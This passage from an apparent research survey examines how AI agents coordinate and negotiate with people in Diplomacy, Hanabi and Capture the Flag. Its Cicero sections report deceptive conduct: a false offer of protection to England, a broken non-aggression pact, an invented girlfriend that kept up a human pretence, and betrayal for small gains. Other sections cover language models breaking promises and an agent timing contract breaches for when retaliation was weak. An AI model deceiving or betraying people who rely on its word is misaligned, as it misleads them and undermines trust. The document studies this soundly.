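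Players may support anyone's units, so they can use support orders to suggest an attack or offer an alliance. Supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is threatening signals friendship. Players also propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. That order has meaning only by convention, like the lamp in the Cat and Dog game, while a support order can also help the other player directly. Everyone sees all the orders, and a unit used to send a signal usually can't do anything more useful that turn.

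### Why self-play goes wrong among people

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, showed that self-play can produce incompatible habits in a simple traffic game for ten simulated drivers. The drivers learned to keep to one side of the road in some training runs and to the other side in others, so drivers from different runs did worse together. The researchers then gave a new agent a few recorded moves from the group it would join, and rewarded it during self-play for matching them. This made the agent much more likely to learn the group's side, even though there were too few moves for it to learn to drive well by imitation alone.

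In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in Diplomacy. Their agent, DORA, learned without any human games and beat top players in a two-player version, where each player's gain is the other's loss. In the seven-player game, they tested it with SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games. One DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11.0 per cent, and one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1 per cent. Each did worse than average when outnumbered, which suggests that they were following incompatible strategies. DORA also did poorly when placed among six DORA agents from a different training run, averaging only 7.5 or 3.2 per cent, depending on which run supplied the single agent.

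A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it is meant to help. Suppose two allies want to take a province from a third player. One must attack while the other supports, because two attacks would block each other and two support orders would leave nobody attacking. Either ally could take either role, but they have to settle on the same plan without discussing it.

### Human-regularised play

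An agent could avoid these problems by copying people, but imitators often play worse than the people they learned from, especially in games that require planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL, described in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). The method searches for high-value actions but penalizes departures from human play.

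Let τ(a) be the probability that a model of human play gives to action a, π(a) the probability that the agent gives it, and Q(a) the action's estimated value. The agent chooses π to maximise

average value of its actions − λ × D(π, τ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones:

D(π, τ) = sum over all actions of π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)].

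At the best choice of π, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. This means that Q(a) − λ ln[π(a)/τ(a)] must be the same for every action, which gives

π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The agent multiplies each action's human probability by exp(Q(a)/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose people choose action A 80 per cent of the time and action B 20 per cent, and the actions have values of 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the products are 0.8e¹ ≈ 2.17 and 0.2e² ≈ 1.48, so the agent chooses A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.40. With λ = 0.2, the probabilities are about 0.03 and 0.97. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.72. If the human model gave every action the same probability, the formula would be the same as in off-belief learning, with λ in place of T.

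In Diplomacy, the value of an action depends on what the six other players do at the same time. The program therefore repeatedly guesses everyone's choices, adjusts each player's probabilities in response to the others, and averages the results.

Jacob and colleagues found that a small penalty could make an agent stronger and more human-like. With λ = 0.001, the Diplomacy agent scored higher against imitators of people than an agent without a penalty, and predicted human orders more accurately. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. In chess, adding a similarly restrained search to a program that imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 made it stronger and raised the share of their moves it predicted from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. A likely reason is that good players look ahead, which an imitator without search doesn't do.

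### How Diplodocus uses the penalty

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into self-play to train Diplodocus. (Meta AI, where most of them worked, used a related planner in Cicero, its agent for Diplomacy with messages.)

On each turn, Diplodocus considers up to 30 likely actions for each player. It treats each player's λ, which sets how closely that player follows human habits, as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. It then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01. The higher value makes its openings more varied and more like those people play.

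Diplodocus therefore assumes that other players stay closer to human play than it is required to. If a win is worth 1 and λ = 0.1, the formula implies that an action people choose a thousand times less often than another must be worth about 0.69 more to be equally likely. With λ = 0.0001, the required advantage is less than 0.001. Human habits therefore have little effect on Diplodocus's final choice unless actions are almost equally good, although the list of 30 candidates may already have excluded many of the strangest moves.

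### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games. Diplodocus-High was trained with higher values of λ than Diplodocus-Low, so its training kept it closer to human play. The researchers also entered DORA and BRBot. BRBot was trained to score as highly as possible against agents that imitated people, with no penalty for departing from human play itself.

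Sixty-two people took part, from beginners to experts. Each game had six human players and one agent. The humans knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The researchers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. The ranking below covers the 43 players, including the four agents, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents and the advantages of some starting positions.

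| Player | Average score | Rank | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% | 2 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 50 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 50 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 50 |

The standard error of each Diplodocus average is 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that either version was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. Still, Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits the earlier evidence that DORA had learned a way of playing that did not suit games with people.

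Three experts also each reviewed 28 games, seven by each agent, without knowing which agent was playing. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. One expert criticised DORA for failing to allow for vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, its moves repeatedly seemed to rely on Russia not attacking.

The experts disagreed about whether the agents' signals made sense. One thought Diplodocus-Low signalled alliances in very human ways, while another found many of its support orders meaningless. They had reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. BRBot signalled friendship to almost everyone, which one expert pointed out was no more informative than signalling it to nobody.

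### Moves that looked like acts of war

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero's development, described a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes his account in a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Early in the game, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which people playing without messages would often see as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units in place, although this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took the support as an offer to work together and accepted it, but when he left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

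Zijlstra's reading of the signals was reasonable, but it was not a reliable way to predict the next turn. The story doesn't show that Diplodocus had planned the betrayal when it sent the signals. One of the experts who reviewed the tournament noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes abandoned one before benefiting from it. An agent that works this way could offer friendship because it looks useful now, then attack a turn later because the position has changed, which would hurt the ally about as much as a planned betrayal.

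Diplodocus also built fleets as Germany, which people usually play with armies. The fleets helped it attack Scandinavia but left its border with France weak. According to Zijlstra, most people playing France still held back because they did not see a Germany with so many fleets as a threat. In another game, as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, even though it could build new units only at centres there. It later recaptured territory there and finished in a very strong position.

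Zijlstra learned from these games and, when under attack, now puts more effort into taking easily defended regions, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, and less into protecting home centres. But Zijlstra still avoids the full German opening, which depends too heavily on one alliance, even though it might improve results on average. Dharna and colleagues explain this difference by noting that Diplodocus learned to maximise its average score, while people often give more weight to the worst case. These accounts are one player's recollections of striking games, so they show what Diplodocus could do but not how often it did so.

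### The same idea in Hanabi

Hanabi partners share the same goal, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted human-regularised play to two-player Hanabi in three steps.

The researchers first trained an imitator on about 235,000 games from BoardGameArena. It averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. They then had it search for better moves, with various penalties for departing from human play, and trained a new model on the resulting games. This produced simulated partners of different strengths that still played somewhat like people. Paired with copies of itself, the new model averaged between about 21.8 and 22.7 points, depending on the penalty.

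In the second step, Hu and colleagues trained an agent to play well with these partners, again with a small penalty for unusual moves. Without this penalty, an agent can learn odd moves that draw a good response from the simulated partner but confuse a person. Finally, the agent searches again during the game, staying close to its trained policy unless that policy seems likely to cause a serious mistake. They called the complete method piKL3.

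The first trial had 56 testers of varying skill. Each played one game with piKL3, one with a human expert and one with a baseline agent. The baseline was trained to play well with the original imitator, without penalties or search. Players could not chat or tell from usernames who was human. Teams that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
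|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The total also includes two newcomers. Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, but the standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so their lead is uncertain. The difference between the two agents is far too small to show that the penalties and search helped.

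The human experts did best with other experts, probably because they shared conventions from the same forums and discussion groups. Each had played for more than 500 hours, but that did not prepare them well for playing with beginners. The agents had learned from a wider range of players and were less familiar with the experts' conventions, so what "human-like" means for such agents depends on whose games they learn from.

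In a second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the baseline, and got perfect scores in 31.9 per cent and 22.5 per cent of games respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Experts could learn each agent's habits over the series, so the trial no longer tested play with unfamiliar partners.

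### Is a human-like agent easier to understand?

The penalty in piKL makes an agent favor moves that are likely under a model of how people play. This is close to predictability but does not ensure legibility, because a common human move can fit several plans and the formula does not reward the agent for choosing a move that makes its plan clearer.

The experts' comments on Diplodocus suggest that an agent can seem human without being easy to work with. One expert considered Diplodocus-High the most human-like agent, though boring, and least wanted to work with it because it seemed to play only for itself. The same expert preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because it was "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances". This is only one opinion, but it concerns what would make a partner switch sides, which is what an ally most needs to know.

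Playing like a human still helps when it means using signals people already know. Zijlstra could interpret the support orders because human players use them the same way. If λ sets too strong a penalty, the agent copies people's mistakes, but if the penalty is too weak, it may choose a slightly better move that its partner can't interpret. The partner's confusion can cancel out the advantage of that move in Hanabi, but in Diplomacy confusion may benefit the agent, as it did when people playing France failed to attack a weakly defended Germany. A high score in Diplomacy is therefore weaker evidence that people understood the agent than a high score in a purely cooperative game would be.

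Hu and colleagues compared scores in their Hanabi trials, so they did not test whether people understood piKL3 better than the baseline agent. In the Lincoln Laboratory trial, people had understood one agent much better than the other even though scores were similar.

Telling people how an agent plays can also help them understand it. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi agents trained to follow strategies written in plain language. People coordinated much better with the agents when they knew the instructions used in training.

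## Cicero: stated intentions and actual moves in Diplomacy

In the full game of Diplomacy, players talk privately in pairs before each turn, and the rules don't enforce their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta agent that plays this version. Cicero plans its moves and then writes messages to fit the plan, so a message about its intentions should be true when sent. But the plan may change before players submit their orders.

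### From a plan to a message

Cicero has a planner that chooses moves and a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that writes messages. An "intent" links the two by listing orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to, for the current turn and a short way beyond.

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to train the language model to write messages that fit an intent. They had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, but no record of what each sender had been planning. The orders that followed a message were a poor guide, because the sender might have lied or changed their mind. The researchers therefore trained another model to infer a player's orders from the conversation. They left out the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest, judging by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that message,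 added a line from each player confirming the orders, and had the model predict both players' orders. In a small test, 97 per cent of the labels matched the message.

During a game, the planner supplies the intent. It predicts everyone's orders with the same kind of human-regularised planning as Diplodocus, but its model of human play also takes the conversation into account. Cicero discounts a promise only if breaking it would clearly benefit the other player, and it has no separate component for detecting lies.

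In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero puts the chance that the English fleet will withdraw at 85 per cent and withdraws its own. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent and keeps its armies on the coast. If England accepts on condition that France also moves two armies away, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, since moving them would leave it too exposed.

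The planner chooses one set of orders for Cicero and, for the recipient, whichever of the likely orders would help Cicero most. An intent in which Cicero enters Bulgaria with the recipient's help might produce the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Two expert players checked unfiltered messages from 126 situations and found that 93 per cent fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version without intents.

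Cicero then discards many of its draft messages. In its games with people, sixteen classifiers trained to spot nonsense rejected 53 per cent of them. Another filter rejected about 19 per cent because they made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In an earlier test, that filter caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan. A list of about 100 banned words and phrases, including "timezone", blocks some of the messages in which Cicero would talk as if it had a private life.

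Another filter removes messages that could hurt Cicero's strategy. If the plan includes an attack, the language model may reveal it to the victim. In sensitive situations, Cicero therefore compares eight possible messages, estimates how the recipient would react to each and how well its own orders would then do, and drops the worst three. Cicero is honest only in a limited sense, because it avoids contradicting its plan but also avoids some messages that would reveal it.

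### Changing the plan after speaking

Cicero recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. What it said earlier still has some influence, because the planner slightly favours orders that a person would give after the same conversation. It chooses the action with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability that a person would choose it after this conversation),

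where a win is worth 1. Suppose that people who had made a certain promise would keep it a hundred times as often as they would break it. Breaking it then costs Cicero 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will break the promise if that raises its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points, in a game where the average player scores 14.3 per cent.

A change of plan does not prompt Cicero to warn its ally. The model that decides when to write uses the conversation and the board but not Cicero's intents. Two rules make Cicero write more often in the first two years of the game and when its initial plan for the turn involves cooperation. Neither rule responds to a later change of plan. Cicero also evaluates messages only in terms of the current turn's orders, so it doesn't account for how a broken promise will affect the relationship.

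### Forty games with people who did not know

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8 per cent. The six opponents in each game shared the rest, averaging 12.4 per cent each, so the more useful comparison is with the 14.3 per cent that equal players would average. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

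The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that it was an AI. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to find the agent so that they could attack it. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, and nobody voiced a suspicion during a game that it was an AI, though one player did in a chat afterwards. The researchers later told all the players about Cicero and asked permission to publish the conversations.

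Cicero can therefore negotiate successfully with strangers who think it is human. The league results don't show how much of its success came from talking, or how people would respond if they knew it was an AI.

### Twenty-four games with people who did know

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure Cicero's communication separately from its tactics. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats, for a total of 69 human and 99 Cicero seats. The players came from Diplomacy forums and received at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They knew they were facing a bot but had to guess which opponents were human.

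Before each round of talks, people entered the orders they would give if nobody said anything. They then marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. For Cicero, the researchers took the initial plans from its logs. They also trained a program to extract the moves mentioned in a message, which allowed them to define two measures:

- A player breaks a commitment by promising an action, or agreeing to someone's proposal of it, and then leaving it out of the final orders.
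- Player A persuades player B if A suggests an action that was not in B's orders before the talks but is in B's final orders.

For example, Germany breaks a commitment if it agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway. England persuades Germany if Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden at England's suggestion. Neither measure accounts for motives, so an honest change of mind counts as a broken commitment, and a player who changes orders for some other reason counts as persuaded if anyone suggested the new orders.

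Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The result is still strong, but less lopsided than 20 out of 24 sounds. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power, although the difference was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

People became better at spotting Cicero as the game went on. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their identification score rose from 0.58 after the first turn of moves to 0.81 at the end, and reached 0.77 even for people playing against Cicero for the first time. Although a player who called every opponent a bot would have been right about two times in three, Cicero no longer passed easily as human once people were looking for a bot.

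| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient thought it was a lie | Broken commitments detected | Success rate of attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke commitments less often than they did. Their suspicions were a poor guide to lying, as they caught only five of the 45 lies that other people admitted to telling them. In 45 per cent of survey responses, people agreed that the human players communicated transparently, compared with 17 per cent for the AI players. An odd or inconsistent message can look dishonest, and knowing that a bot was present may have made people warier.

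People also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report this as 3.7 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for lies to other people, but both figures are percentages of all the messages people sent. People wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so lies made up closer to 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2 per cent of their messages to other people. People still lied more to Cicero, and USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) adds that they did so once they had recognised it as an AI. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

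The evidence that Cicero broke fewer commitments is weaker than the evidence that it was less persuasive. Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten of those that experts found. It looked for specific moves, so it could not detect a false promise of alliance, and it checked back only as far as the previous message. The comparison rests on 53 flagged messages from Cicero to people and 98 from people, and the program's accuracy may differ between Cicero's messages and people's.

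About four in five of the cases flagged as persuasion were real. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in roughly 8 per cent of messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. Some players may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a bot. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, gave USC Viterbi a different explanation: Cicero can work out what moves to make but isn't very convincing, and it doesn't react much to what other players say.

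### How much the messages helped

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats to find out whether talking helps it win. Three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three sent their normal messages. In another third, only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest, random messages from old games replaced theirs.

The best condition, messages about moves, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France rather than Russia, the middling power, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times as many.

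This supports the view that Cicero wins mainly through tactics, but it is weaker evidence about the value of talking to people. Copies of Cicero plan in the same way, so they may have little useful information to exchange, and they were the hardest players to persuade in the games with people. The interval also includes a worthwhile gain of almost one centre.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

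Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI's Cicero web page presents its honesty as one of its strengths. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the published games and concluded the opposite. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth, so an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or desires of its own. They also argue that an honest commitment requires a player to be sincere when making it and to keep it afterwards, and that Cicero failed to do either.

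Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could go ahead with the invasion. In another game, as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it wrote "I am on the phone with my gf" to explain its absence.

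A message that was true when Cicero sent it can become false when the plan changes. That could well explain the attack on Russia, but Cicero's own account of its reasons is weak evidence because its language model writes such explanations without a record of why the planner changed course. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited control over how Cicero explained its actions.

The reply works less well for England. Park and colleagues note that Cicero offered protection only after it had planned the betrayal with Germany, so a change of mind is a strained explanation. Cicero's design suggests a better one. An intent lists orders only for Cicero and the recipient, so when Cicero wrote to England, the intent contained nothing about Germany's attack. A list of orders also cannot express a promise to help *if* somebody invades. The language model had to supply what the intent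 left out, and it had access to the conversation with Germany. It was also trained on human games, where players with such a plan may well lie about it. The researchers had removed suspicious turns only from the training data of the model that labelled intents.

On this account, the planner did not aim to create a false belief, but England formed one, and it helped Cicero. That meets Park and colleagues' definition of deception if it happened systematically. Peter Park told Courthouse News that the team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players". But examples do not establish a rate, and the only measured rate suggests that Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did. The program used to measure that rate would probably have missed the false offer to England, which concerned an alliance more than a specific move.

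Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend is different because it involved no plan. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the language model tended to invent details of a personal life, and they used a word list to try to stop it. The claim looks like careless imitation of human chat, but it also helped maintain the pretence that Cicero was human, which the researchers had chosen when they entered it anonymously.

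"Largely honest" is a fair description of Cicero by the standards of Diplomacy players, but it isn't a guarantee. A developer's stronger statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally is weaker than it seems, because it rules out only intentional betrayal, and an ally who loses three centres can't check whether Cicero intended it.

### Promises by general-purpose language models

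Cicero needed years of human games to learn Diplomacy, but by 2025 ordinary language models could play the full game from a text description of the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) examined whether four of them kept their promises. Each model played France in eight games against other language models. One copy of GPT-4o identified and classified France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. A failure to act counted as a broken promise.

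Overall, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent; the other two models fell in between. The rate depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Share of promises broken | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
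| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategy, with models breaking the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern, because a model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires one exact order that matches the other player's move. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders caused particular trouble. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a record of what the model intended to do when it made the promise, like the one Wongkamjan and colleagues took from Cicero's logs.

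The judges were also imperfect. When the researchers ran the judge at three settings on 50 messages, its verdicts agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. These figures cannot be compared directly with Cicero's 0.8 per cent, because that is a share of all messages and most messages contain no promise. Newer models may behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that promises can restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as it grew powerful. In games without messages it outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points and could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. That is a guess from one pair of models, but it suggests that taking promises seriously may lower a player's score.

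### Talking like a person

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied how people and language models try to persuade other players. They used a language model to label eight tactics in human games: discussing moves, passing on information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts.

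Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). But players who write more use more of every tactic, and players who are doing well may have more allies to write to, so the correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains.

Li and colleagues then had three fairly small language models write one player's next reply in 1,000 negotiations from human games. All three used reassurance and personal thoughts differently from people, which the researchers describe as a general weakness in the relational side of negotiation. The model furthest from human style had been trained to imitate a reasoning model, and it differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. Further training on 18,420 messages from people who were gaining territory brought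 all three models closer to human style.

None of these models played a full game, so nobody knows whether the change would have helped them win. It would not necessarily have made them more reliable, because an agent that learns to reassure people as skilfully as a good Diplomacy player could make its promises more convincing without keeping more of them.

### What a promise is worth when nothing binds it

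An ally deciding whether to rely on Cicero needs to know how likely Cicero is to submit the order it promised. Conditioning messages on a plan makes them more accurate when they are written, but it doesn't stop the plan from changing later. The calculation for the lamp in the Cat and Dog game applies here too. If the ally would gain one centre from a kept promise, lose three from a broken one, and gain or lose nothing by playing safe, it should rely on the promise only if the promise is more than 75 per cent likely to hold.

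Relying on Cicero's promise can make Cicero less likely to keep it, because an ally who leaves a border open makes an attack more profitable. Cicero will go back on its word for an expected gain of little more than a percentage point. Unlike a partner in Hanabi or Overcooked, a Diplomacy player often gains by letting an ally down, so a stated intention is most useful when the speaker would want to carry it out anyway.

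Other players can discourage betrayal by making the betrayer worse off. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied this with Diplomacy agents that could agree on formal contracts for the next turn. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Without binding contracts, agents that broke agreements whenever it benefited them won two to three times as often as those that kept them.

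The researchers then added agents that punished a contract-breaker for the rest of the game, even when this hurt their own results. Once these punishing agents were in the majority, they won more often than habitual contract-breakers. Cicero's opponents could also retaliate within a game, but the league hid usernames during play, so it would have been hard to retaliate in later games. Cicero's planner also did not consider how a betrayal would affect later negotiations.

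Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent, playing against six punishers, to choose the best moment to break its contracts. It kept at least 99.7 per cent of them and won only 1 to 2 per cent more often than the punishers. In one version, the games in which it broke a contract lasted 101 turns on average, and the first breach came around turn 82, when the others had little strength left to retaliate. The threat of punishment had made its messages almost entirely truthful, but an ally could have learned very little from its long record of kept promises about what it would do near the end.

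## Teammates in shooters and battle arenas

In team shooters and battle arenas, teams stay the same for the whole match, so teammates can't switch sides as they can in Diplomacy. Unlike Hanabi and Overcooked, these games also have opponents to beat. An agent that beats opponents easily can win the match for its team while hardly cooperating, so a high win rate is weaker evidence of teamwork than a high score in Hanabi or Overcooked.

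### Capture the Flag with random teammates

Capture the Flag is a mode of the shooter Quake III Arena. Each team guards a flag at its base. To score, a player touches the other team's flag to pick it up, then carries it back to their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base, and a tagged flag carrier drops the flag. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

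Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents for this game at DeepMind. The agents received only the screen's pixels and the game's points. Each played about 450,000 two-against-two games on randomly generated maps. For every game, the training program picked an agent, added three others of similar skill and split the four into teams at random. Fixed pairs had caused trouble because one agent could leave all the work to the other and "just sit in the corner and do nothing", as Max Jaderberg told Lu for *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (2019).

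A win or loss at the end of a match gave the agents too little to learn from. Each agent therefore had its own set of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or seeing a teammate capture one. An agent that was clearly weaker than another copied the stronger one's network and rewards, sometimes with small random changes. Over time, this process produced rewards that led to wins.

Forty people with experience of first-person games then played seven matches each, with a random mix of people and agents as teammates and opponents. They could not talk to one another, and the researchers did not tell them which players were agents. When two agents faced two people, the agents captured 16 more flags per match on average. Pairs of people never beat a pair of agents, while a person teamed with an agent had about a 5 per cent chance of beating one.

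Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues report in *Capture the Flag* (2019), an article on DeepMind's website, that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other people. The article gives no figures for the survey. Lu adds that participants preferred agents as teammates and that mixed pairs did better than pairs of people. The people in the comparison were strangers who could not speak to each other, which is a low standard for teamwork. Some players may have given the agents credit for cooperating because their team was winning. In the Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues, ratings of a partner's cooperativity closely followed ratings of its competence.

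### Why population training worked here but not in purely cooperative games

Strouse and colleagues, who developed Fictitious Co-Play for Overcooked, point out that agents trained in a population have cooperated with people in competitive team games but not in games where everyone shares one score. They argue this is because a shared score encourages the whole population to play the same way.

The lever game shows how this can happen. Suppose 30 agents learn together, and slightly more of them happen to pull lever 3 than any other lever. The rest can score more by switching to lever 3, so eventually all 30 pull it. The population has settled on one private convention, just as self-play agents do.

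When everyone in a competitive game plays the same way, an agent can gain by doing something its opponents are not prepared for. This may have kept more variety in the Capture the Flag population, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity as a limitation of their method. The random maps probably helped too, as random kitchens later did in Overcooked.

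Human mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two small examples. In a game of pure conflict, an agent picks the option that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In a game with a shared score, it picks the option that should earn 8 points, but the pair gets only 1 if its partner blunders. An agent that expects perfect play therefore does better than expected against human opponents and worse than expected with human partners. In Capture the Flag, the opponents' mistakes can make up for the teammate's.

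The game also requires few conventions. Taking an unguarded flag usually helps the team whatever the teammate is doing, whereas many Hanabi hints are useless unless the partner interprets them correctly.

### How much of the team's success is the agent's own skill?

Carroll and colleagues suspected that human-AI teams had done well in Capture the Flag because of the agents' individual ability. The rating system that Jaderberg and colleagues used makes it possible to estimate how much ability alone could explain. It treats a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings. If d is one team's total minus the other's, the first team's chance of winning is

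1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

This formula doesn't account for how well teammates work together. If a person and an agent have a 5 per cent chance of beating two agents, the formula puts them about 511 points behind. Both teams include an agent, so the 511 points is the gap between the other agent and the person. The same mixed pair would be 511 points ahead of two people and should beat them about 95 per cent of the time. Mixed pairs could therefore do much better than pairs of people even if their teamwork was nothing special. Better evidence of cooperation would be mixed pairs winning more often than their members' ratings predicted.

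The agents had quicker reflexes and better aim than people. They fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, against 559 for people, and hit with 80 per cent of their shots, against 48 per cent. But they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. In a later experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won only 21 per cent of the time against them. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Reflexes were therefore not the agents' only advantage, but the rest may not have been teamwork, since finding a quick way to a flag is also an individual skill.

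A test without opponents provides more direct evidence of teamwork. Pairs of agents had to fetch as many flags as they could on maps they had never seen. They averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the game's scripted bots and 9 for agents trained by self-play. The agents could evidently share a task, although each was paired with a copy of itself.

Two professional games testers spent six hours playing against the agents on one map. They charted the routes the agents preferred, talked to each other to avoid them, and then won consistently. On maps that changed every match, they won only 25 per cent of the time. The agents' routes were predictable enough for people to learn, which could be useful to a teammate, but learning them took far longer than the 35 minutes each participant played in the main tournament.

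### A skilled teammate or one that stays close

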